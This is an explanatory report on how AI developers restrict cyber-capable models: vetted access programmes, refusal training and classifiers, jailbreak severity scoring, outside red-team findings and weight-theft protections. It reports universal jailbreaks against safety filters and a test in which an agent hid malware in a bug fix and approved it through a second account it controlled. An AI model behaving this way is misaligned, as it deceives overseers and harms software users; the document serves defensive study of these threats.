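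Outside opinion on the restriction was divided. The software developer Simon Willison supported it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion in which some people suspected the restriction was marketing and recalled GPT-2, an earlier model announced but held back over safety concerns. Partners later found so many flaws that Mythos is hard to dismiss as hype, though a restriction can be both prudent and good publicity.

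On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a group based in more than 15 countries, with more members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI mainly asks whether an applicant is trustworthy and has legitimate work to do. Anthropic instead starts with how many people depend on the applicant's software, so it could leave out a trustworthy small firm.

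In the same announcement, Anthropic said it wanted to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, but that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had safeguards that were strong and precise enough. A week later, it added Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to its list of Covered Models, with Fable for general use and Mythos for approved partners. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, the 5.1 versions of Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to one of Anthropic's Opus models, while Mythos relaxes those limits for vetted defenders and researchers.

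The hand-off reduces the harm from filter errors, because a defender whose request is wrongly flagged as an attack may still get an answer from another model. But a defender without Mythos approval loses the strongest model when the work becomes difficult. Governments can also override a developer's choice of users. In June, a US export-control directive ordered the suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

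The split and the Cyber Verification Program both brought Anthropic closer to tiered access. Anthropic planned to expand the program so that many more organisations could use Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks. OpenAI moved in the opposite direction when it reserved GPT-6 Cyber for selected Red customers. The two companies now disagree more about how quickly to expand access to their strongest tools than about whether to restrict it.

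### How wide the circle should be

Both companies base their arguments on urgency. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Some might release them without safeguards against misuse. This short head start strengthens the case for giving access first to the maintainers of widely used software. But it also leaves everyone else little time to prepare, and repairing shared software doesn't fix a utility's own badly configured network.

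Anthropic's own estimate is a strong argument for extending access beyond a small group. It said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By June, Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) put the number of approved organisations and workspaces in its programme at 2,000 by September. That is ten times as many, but only about 1% of the need even if Anthropic's estimate is read as just 200,000.

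Another objection to limiting access to small groups is that it is unfair. In arguing for Daybreak, OpenAI says that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", since hospitals, businesses and governments all run software that attackers can reach. Yet tiered access is also biased, as O’Shei (2026) points out in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, because vetting helps companies that can afford the contracts and compliance work. The open-source projects those companies depend on have no comparable budgets, and their maintainers have to deal with what automated discovery tools find.

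The companies have responded mostly with money and help. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, which it aimed to have used within six months. Open-source maintainers are eligible, along with water systems, electricity operators, local governments and community banks. Anthropic included the Linux Foundation among its launch partners and donated $4 million. This partly answers O'Shei's objection, but a volunteer with free access to a model still has to find time to check its findings and repair the code.

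Restricted release is easier to supervise. A developer with 50 partners can know what each is working on and phone one whose usage looks strange. With 2,000 organisations, it has to rely much more on automated monitoring and on the customers' own administrators. OpenAI's extra sign-in rules, project controls and address lists are a reasonable substitute, but they show only that a request came from an approved place, not that the work was legitimate. A drafter who wants wide access should therefore budget for more investigators as the programme grows.

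A more basic objection to vetting is that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will soon offer the same abilities. If so, vetting would burden honest users and barely delay attackers. OpenAI accepted much of the premise in February, when it wrote that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, some of them open-weight. It concluded that defenders should get strong tools first. Like OpenAI's wider case for broad access, that conclusion is sound only if defenders use the extra time to fix vulnerabilities.

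The open-weight objection does count against restrictions that outlast their purpose. Once anyone can download a model that does a task, there is little reason to require a hardware key and a business check before a hosted model will do it. OpenAI's tiers are already somewhat flexible, since Blue users get relaxed safeguards on older models while the newest models stay in Red. A written policy could also commit the developer to review each restriction when an unrestricted model reaches the same level of capability.

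### Finding flaws and getting them fixed

The programmes have produced large numbers of findings, but the counts measure different things.

| Source of findings | What the models found or did | What the company reported about repair |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, by June 2026 | More than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws | No count in the June announcement |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, by August 2026 | More than 400 flaws in an operating-system kernel, at least five in a mobile operating system, three critical ones in a database | Disclosure and repair in progress |
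| GPT-6 models, by November 2026 | At least 81 new flaws in Firefox, exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, a critical flaw in the compression tool Brotli | Owners informed and all flaws patched |

The November figures are the most encouraging because they include repairs, although a maintainer's patch protects only the people who install it. The Linux figure counts flaws for which the model built an exploit, whereas the Glasswing figure counts flaws of a given severity that partners found, so comparing them doesn't show which programme achieved more.

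Developers usually report such flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer privately and withholds the details while the maintainer prepares a fix. OpenAI's account of a flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, shows how much work one finding can involve. Part of the engine skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, which could produce an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the engine could wrongly treat the position as valid and skip another check. An attacker could use this mistake to read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. An attacker generally needs a second flaw to escape the protective layer around the engine, and GPT-5.6-Cyber found one. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the flaw and gave it the public identifier CVE-2026-15903.

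Anthropic said in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, and OpenAI likewise says vulnerability reports protect no one on their own. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches and check software before release. Anthropic planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them, and to make its reports easier for open-source maintainers to act on. OpenAI helps fund Patch the Planet, an initiative founded with the security firm Trail of Bits. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), the initiative helps open-source maintainers manage and repair flaws that people find with AI tools.

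Slow installation creates a further problem because a public patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Astra's ExploitBench results show how well a model can use that information. Once a maintainer publishes a fix, a hospital that takes three months to install it may be in more danger than before. A developer can reduce this risk by warning operators of essential services in advance and by spacing out its reports when a maintainer is overloaded. A drafter should ask an access programme to publish how many flaws it has confirmed, reported and seen patched, and how long each stage took, because the total number found is weak evidence that anyone is safer.

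### Reaching hospitals and utilities through intermediaries

In June, OpenAI opened a partner programme that lets security companies use its models in the products and services they sell, to reach organisations that can't run a specialised cyber model themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists consultancies such as Accenture, IBM and KPMG, the testing specialists NCC Group and SpecterOps, and suppliers such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. By September, partners were announcing more than 35 products and services. OpenAI also began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of US public bodies, to train public-sector and water-system staff and help them prioritise repairs.

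Only the partner has access to the model, so a hospital gets a test or a repaired system without a login that a criminal could steal. The partner also has skilled staff and usually knows the hospital's network. But one partner may serve hundreds of clients, and a thief who takes over its account could disguise an attack on any of them as ordinary work. OpenAI may also find it harder to tell which client a request concerns. Much the same difficulty led it to limit GPT-5.4-Cyber on third-party platforms.

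OpenAI says that safeguards for partner work "can include" identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the job. A stricter policy would make some of these compulsory. At the least, a partner should keep each client's work separate and record who the client is, which systems the client has agreed to have tested and when the permission ends. The developer could then check a suspicious request against a specific job.

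### When vetting goes wrong

Identity checks can fail because of technical faults as well as attacks. On a support page from autumn 2026, OpenAI apologised for a fault in its verification process. It had fixed the fault, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. The removal suggests the fault let some people through without a proper check, though OpenAI doesn't confirm this or say how many accounts were affected.

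Strict account security also locks out honest people. A Blue user whose account no longer has a qualifying key can lose access and must repeat the identity check after fixing the problem. Someone who has lost every way of signing in but kept a recovery key must wait 48 hours before completing recovery. The wait gives the real owner time to notice a thief's attempt, but it could leave a defender without the model during an incident. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. A fair policy would let users appeal to someone with the authority to change the decision.

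### A small penetration-testing firm applies

Suppose the firm hired to test the water utility's defences has six employees. Each tester could apply to OpenAI for Blue as an individual, with a paid plan, a hardware key and an identity check. Blue might let a tester build an exploit for a published flaw and try it on a local copy of the utility's software. The August results suggest that Blue would refuse most of the advanced requests in a full penetration test. The firm needs Red for those, and must apply for it as a business.

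The firm fills in the form, passes Persona's check and describes its work. OpenAI lists authorised penetration testing as an intended use of Red, and it allows tests on systems the customer doesn't own if their owner has given explicit permission. But the onboarding guide restricts Daybreak to a customer's internal work and specifically excludes "externally offered security services", which are what the firm sells.

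That leaves the partner programme, which does cover client work and penetration testing. The firm should apply with a written agreement from the utility that lists the systems it may test, the dates, and any that are off limits, such as live pump controls. OpenAI invites security companies and consultancies to apply and sets no minimum size in its announcement. But a six-person firm will find it harder than Accenture to run single sign-on, separate its clients' work and answer questions about its security. The firm would need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

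The firm maintains no software on which millions of people depend, so it doesn't resemble the partners Anthropic has chosen for Glasswing. It has a better chance with the Cyber Verification Program, if Anthropic counts a test of one utility as a specific defensive task. Otherwise it can use Fable and accept that some of its requests will go to an Opus model or get no answer. Price is a smaller obstacle than approval. Mythos Preview costs $25 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens, so a job that used 20 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens would cost $750.

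The utility may still benefit from Glasswing without hiring anyone. If the company that makes its remote-access software is a partner, Mythos might find the flaw there, and one patch would protect every customer that installed it. The utility would still need a tester, because a supplier's patch won't fix a password the utility never changed or a pump controller it left connected to the internet. OpenAI could clarify that tester's position by stating in its onboarding guide whether a small firm working under a client's written authorisation can use Red directly or must first become a partner.

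## Blocking harmful requests and ranking the failures

Most customers never apply for special access, so they use a model with all its safeguards on. To let fewer attackers through, a developer must either build a better filter or block more honest users.

### From prompt to answer

Developers start with refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), that family of models helps with security education, debugging and human-directed searches for flaws, but should refuse to develop advanced malware or chain exploits against other people's live systems. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, Astra also has a stricter setting in which it refuses most dual-use requests.

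Refusal training is not enough by itself. OpenAI tested its models, with no other safeguards running, on a fixed set of prompts written to defeat earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the cyber prompts and Astra refused 91.5%. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so the improvement is probably not just memorisation.

OpenAI's classifiers work in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or about biological and chemical risks. A slower model then compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. Astra, Sol and the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra also have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal calculations while it writes. If those calculations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the output until a separate check determines whether to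 block or resume it.

On a deliberately difficult test set, GPT-5.6's two stages together caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity, compared with 94.8% for biology. The set includes borderline cases and past investigations, so the cyber figure doesn't predict how much the system misses in ordinary use. OpenAI reports the figure without a false-alarm rate, which readers would need to judge the filter.

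When Fable blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to a weaker model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI instead lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. In both cases, an attacker who gets an answer does so without the stronger model's additional abilities.

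Anthropic at first handled requests for help developing frontier language models differently, by letting Fable give a less effective answer without saying so. After complaints, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic then switched to a visible hand-off to Opus 4.8, and Willison reproduced its promise that API customers would also receive a reason for each refusal. A policy should require notice when an answer is degraded. Hidden limits give an attacker less to learn from, but a programmer doing security work who doesn't know about them could install a bad patch.

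### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

After Fable's return to the market in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, evading detection, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
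| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs and malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The exploit that the water utility's tester wants is high-risk dual use, so Fable should block it even if the utility has given written permission. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders also regularly do some of the prohibited activities, such as evading detection. It blocks these activities because they help attackers much more than they help defenders.

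The two dual-use categories are hard to tell apart. The distinction depends partly on whether another widely available model could find the same flaw, and a request to check code for errors doesn't show how obscure those errors are. The distinction also changes whenever a competitor releases a stronger model.

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty through what it calls a safety margin. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. The margin also limits the harm from small failures, because a user who gets slightly past the filter reaches material that Anthropic would have preferred to allow anyway and is still some distance from the dangerous material. Anthropic made Fable's margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that it could offer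 the model's other abilities widely.

Blocking harmful requests also hinders honest users. OpenAI measured part of the effect on defenders by giving Astra legitimate security tasks, first with standard safeguards and then with Daybreak Blue access. With standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that required a proof-of-concept exploit and 7.4% of the simulated attacks. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92% and 76.9%, respectively. Programmers outside security also lose time. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks could interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

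### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier blocks far more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones blocks 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the blocked requests are harmful.

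The classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score above which to block requests. The rates below are invented, but real filters involve the same kind of trade-off.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.1% | 100 | about 10,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 10 | about 100,000 |
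| Strict | 99.9% | 5% | 1 | about 500,000 |

Moving from the loose cut-off to the middle one stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks about 1,000 more harmless ones for each harmful one stopped. Moving from the middle to the strict cut-off stops only nine more, and blocks about 44,000 more harmless requests for each. The strict cut-off could still be worthwhile if one missed request could help someone shut down a power grid, but not if an attacker could get the same answer from a search engine. Handing blocked requests to a weaker model makes a strict cut-off easier to justify, since most users still get an answer.

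A second stage can stop more harmful requests than the loose cut-off while blocking fewer harmless ones. For example, the middle classifier could flag requests instead of blocking them, and a slower model could review the roughly 101,000 flagged each day. If the reviewer confirms 95% of the harmful requests and clears 95% of the harmless ones, the system stops about 940 harmful requests and blocks only 5,000 harmless ones. Because the slower model reads only about 1% of the traffic, the developer can afford a more expensive check.

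Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August change reduced the number of biology requests Fable handed to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The reduction could come from a more accurate classifier, a looser cut-off or both. Telling which requires the share of harmful requests caught before and after the change. A drafter should therefore require the developer to publish both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate, measured on the same test sets each time.

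The calculation also treats each request as a separate event, but a serious attack takes many steps. OpenAI argues that meaningful help with hacking requires dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each one would soon find the effort prohibitive. If a filter missed 20% of harmful requests at random, five in a row would get through about once in 3,000 attempts. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, so OpenAI prioritizes universal jailbreaks over those that work for a single task.

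### What the Amazon researchers found

Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Within three days of Fable's launch, the US government learned of the researchers' report and imposed the export controls that took the model off the market.

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all identified the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable's safety margin happened to cover. According to Willison (2026), Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her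 the report, and said Anthropic was not paying her.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

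The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier will handle new ones. CAISI's judgement is more general, but it was reported by the company whose product was off sale, without the supporting test results. Anthropic also admitted that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which the company wants to allow. If Anthropic's account of the finding is right, it made the model less useful for programming in order to block something that would give attackers little help.

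### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable arose partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed a method drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the security industry uses to rate ordinary software flaws.

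The June proposal set out four criteria. A later draft, which Anthropic calls the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, adds scoring rules and five levels, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer rates the jailbreak on each criterion and adds up the points for a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria.

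| Criterion | What earns a high score | How the Amazon finding fares |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Results beyond existing tools that speed up even experts | Zero, if the comparison with weaker models is sound |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or types of attack | Above zero, since it exposed several flaws, but probably low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little effort or skill with AI models needed to mount an attack | Uncertain, since Anthropic gives no figures for effort or retries |
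| Discoverability | Technique already public or easy to find | Uncertain, since it surfaced quickly but came from professional researchers |

The finding therefore scores CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence. A sceptical scorer could challenge the zero for capability gain in two ways. First, the Amazon report shows which flaws Fable found, but not the hardest flaw it could have found with the same technique. Second, the claim that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Anthropic's strongest models comes from Anthropic itself. Settling the point would require an independent tester to try the technique on flaws that only those models can find.

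The comparison also depends on how Anthropic ran the other models. If it used versions with relaxed safeguards, an ordinary criminal might not have been able to get the same results. Anthropic's account doesn't describe the settings. The scale's definition of "existing tools" should make clear whether the term means what a model can do in a laboratory or what a member of the public can get from it.

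Scorers could also disagree about breadth, because flaws in several programs look like several targets, but finding them all is arguably one task. Reviewers may also raise a level at their discretion, so a government could accept every score and still treat the finding as more serious than the company does.

Scores also depend on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored well above zero, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it also means a developer's record can improve because its competitors released stronger models, even if its own filter is no better.

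Other scoring systems use different criteria. For Astra, OpenAI first checked whether a jailbreak produced something its policies forbid, then how much of its hacking ability the model kept when jailbroken. This approach could rate a jailbreak as serious even when a rival's model offers the same help. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, uses its own Jailbreak Evaluation Framework to sort hundreds of submissions a month. In September, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system.

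For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. A drafter could go further and set a deadline for each severity level, so that a CJS-2 report doesn't go unaddressed for months.

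### What outside testers have found

OpenAI's safeguards have the longest public record of outside testing, and the results are mixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder reported that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version.

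AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. A real attacker would probably need longer, because the testers could see the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers, none of which an attacker would have. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

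OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The best jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's hacking ability. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the success rate was 10%, and it fell to zero after further fixes. The zero applies only to that attack, and AISI's results show that others existed.

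Astra did better. Four private firms with long-standing ties to OpenAI looked for jailbreaks that broke its rules while preserving its abilities, and none found one that met the criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then addressed them. The firms' result is encouraging, but OpenAI set the criteria and reported the outcome. AISI's latest work, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), can't confirm that result because it covers models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It measures what an attacker would gain by getting past the filters, not how hard that would be.

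Anthropic said on 30 June, three weeks after Fable's launch, that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. Fable had been off the market for most of that time, so few outsiders had been able to look for one.

Google's safeguards are harder to judge from outside. Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, tried Google's routes for reporting jailbreaks in August. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for disclosing security flaws and directs people to feedback tools inside its products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the jailbreak method, and they get no confirmation that anyone has read the report. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme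 is the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

Anthropic's channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable is more open. Anyone can submit a finding through the reporting platform HackerOne without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected developers and can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, but the company doesn't pay for these reports. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, but participants must keep their findings confidential, even after a fix. This secrecy protects the public while a jailbreak still works, but afterward it mainly prevents outsiders from learning how often the safeguards fail and how quickly the companies fix them.

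Developers also grade most submissions themselves, and they have a reason to be lenient because admitting to a universal jailbreak is bad publicity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale, but they want developers to let an independent expert hear appeals. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected developer at once and publish how long repairs took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process, though developers can ignore the reports.

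## Protecting the model from theft and copying

A developer can fix a reported jailbreak but can't recall a stolen model, and running a model costs far less than training one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimated that generating a thousand tokens costs less than half a cent. RAND also counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing cases at Meta and Mistral.

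### Five levels and the attackers they should stop

RAND's 2024 report introduced the security levels, SL1 to SL5, that some safety frameworks now use. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and asked what it would take to stop each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

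| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular updates, commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Central storage, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
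| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The same state can be an attacker at both SL4 and SL5, depending on how much priority it gives to stealing the weights. By RAND's definition, the top cyber powers can run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve the effort that SL5 is meant to withstand for a handful of targets.

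RAND offers its lists of measures as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer's claim to have reached SL4 is therefore partly a matter of judgement. The claim is more convincing if the developer also reports what happened when skilled outsiders tried to steal the weights, a test that RAND includes in its benchmarks from SL3 upward.

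A developer with a well-secured network can still lose the model if someone leaves a copy on a poorly protected machine. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Any company that allowed this would have failed a basic SL2 measure, however advanced its other defences were.

### What SL4 and SL5 would take

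In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. SL4 was also demanding, because developers could no longer trust general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points and might have to change how they set up data centres.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort, has since turned the top level into a more detailed specification. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls in ten families and builds on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because a developer that wants SL5 by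 2028 or 2029 has to start planning these now. It also treats a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider.

Protecting weights while the model is running is especially hard. Confidential computing uses chip features to shield data from the rest of the machine during processing, so that even an administrator can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though it wasn't ready for production in 2024. Current AI chips still have gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs aren't intended to withstand physical attacks.

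In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposed a national effort to reach the top level. Nevo argues that AI will also make weaker attackers more dangerous. If so, a developer's security level could fall even if its defences stay the same, because a criminal group with a strong hacking model may be able to carry out attacks that once required a state.

Even perfect protection of the weights would leave a developer's research methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal techniques for improving models and proposes five security levels, parallel to those for weights. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal a technique, so controls designed for enormous files don't help much.

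### The main controls

Need-to-know access reduces the number of people who can reach the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted software interfaces can reduce the need for direct access by letting researchers run experiments on the model without being able to copy the weights. In its October 2024 plans for stronger security, Anthropic proposed research tools that gave no direct access to weights.

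Two-person approval prevents one employee, or an attacker with one stolen login, from accessing the model weights alone. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission. The access then expires automatically. The system doesn't cover programs that already read the weights to serve customers, so an attacker who could alter one of those programs wouldn't need permission. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews and cryptographic signatures for some changes to sensitive code.

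Requiring a second person's approval offers little protection if one party can pose as both people. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of the same name, describes a UK AISI test of models with their safeguards removed and internet access enabled. In the most serious case, an agent submitted a genuine bug fix with hidden malware to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved. A developer can guard against this by tying each approval to a verified employee and a physical key.

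The same case shows why developers check their software suppliers. Frontier developers build on thousands of outside components, and one compromised update could let an intruder in. Anthropic scans these components, verifies where its software packages came from and allows only approved programs to run on staff computers. It also buys hardware from vetted vendors. RAND's SL4 goes further and requires specialists to audit the code inside the hardware. At SL5, hardware and software must come from the developer or an extremely reliable source.

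Isolation limits how far an intruder can get. The mildest form divides a network into segments, so that a break-in to the email system doesn't give access to the training cluster. The strictest form, an air gap, allows no connection to outside networks. But RAND's SL5 benchmark exempts production use from complete isolation, because a model can't answer customers over the internet without some connection to it. The copy in daily commercial use may therefore be the hardest to protect. RAND recommends developing specialised devices that would hold the weights and permit only narrow operations on them.

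Developers also encrypt checkpoints, the copies of the weights they save during training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation among its measures to secure Astra's internal development. Encryption protects the weights from a thief who copies the stored files without the key, but not from one who has stolen the key or can read the chip's memory while the model runs. OpenAI doesn't say who holds the keys or whether Astra's weights remain protected while it runs.

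#### Limiting how fast data can leave

Frontier model weights are large, so a developer can slow their theft by capping the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold them. The aim is to make a theft take long enough for someone to notice. Transferring one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second.

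| Size of the stolen file | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 463 days |

The top row also shows the effect of compression. An intruder who stored each weight at a quarter of its original precision would shrink a terabyte to 250 gigabytes, and the model would be slightly worse but still usable. The cap must also limit the combined traffic on all routes, because 100 connections at 1 megabit per second each would carry the terabyte out in less than a day.

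Any limit on outbound data must leave room for the model's own answers. A service that produces 10 million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs 320 megabits per second for the text alone. A thief who could use that much capacity would have the terabyte in seven hours. A developer can set a far lower cap for a research cluster than for a busy commercial service, unless it divides the service into many small units and limits each one separately. Some of RAND's experts thought rate limits extremely useful and almost painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

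In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outbound data preliminary and expected them to become tight enough over time to make it very difficult to steal weights undetected. Setting them had already forced the company to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. A drafter should ask for the limit, the size of the smallest usable copy of the model and the time staff need to detect and stop a transfer, because the limit is useful only if staff can stop a theft before a usable copy has left. The developer could give these figures to an auditor in confidence, since publishing them would help a thief.

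#### Watching insiders, including the models

An employee with legitimate access may be able to steal a model without bypassing any security controls. OpenAI's April action plan lists anomaly detection, tighter control of privileged accounts and records detailed enough to support an investigation. Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights, which no one has a legitimate reason to open, so that any access would be a strong sign of an intruder or a dishonest employee.

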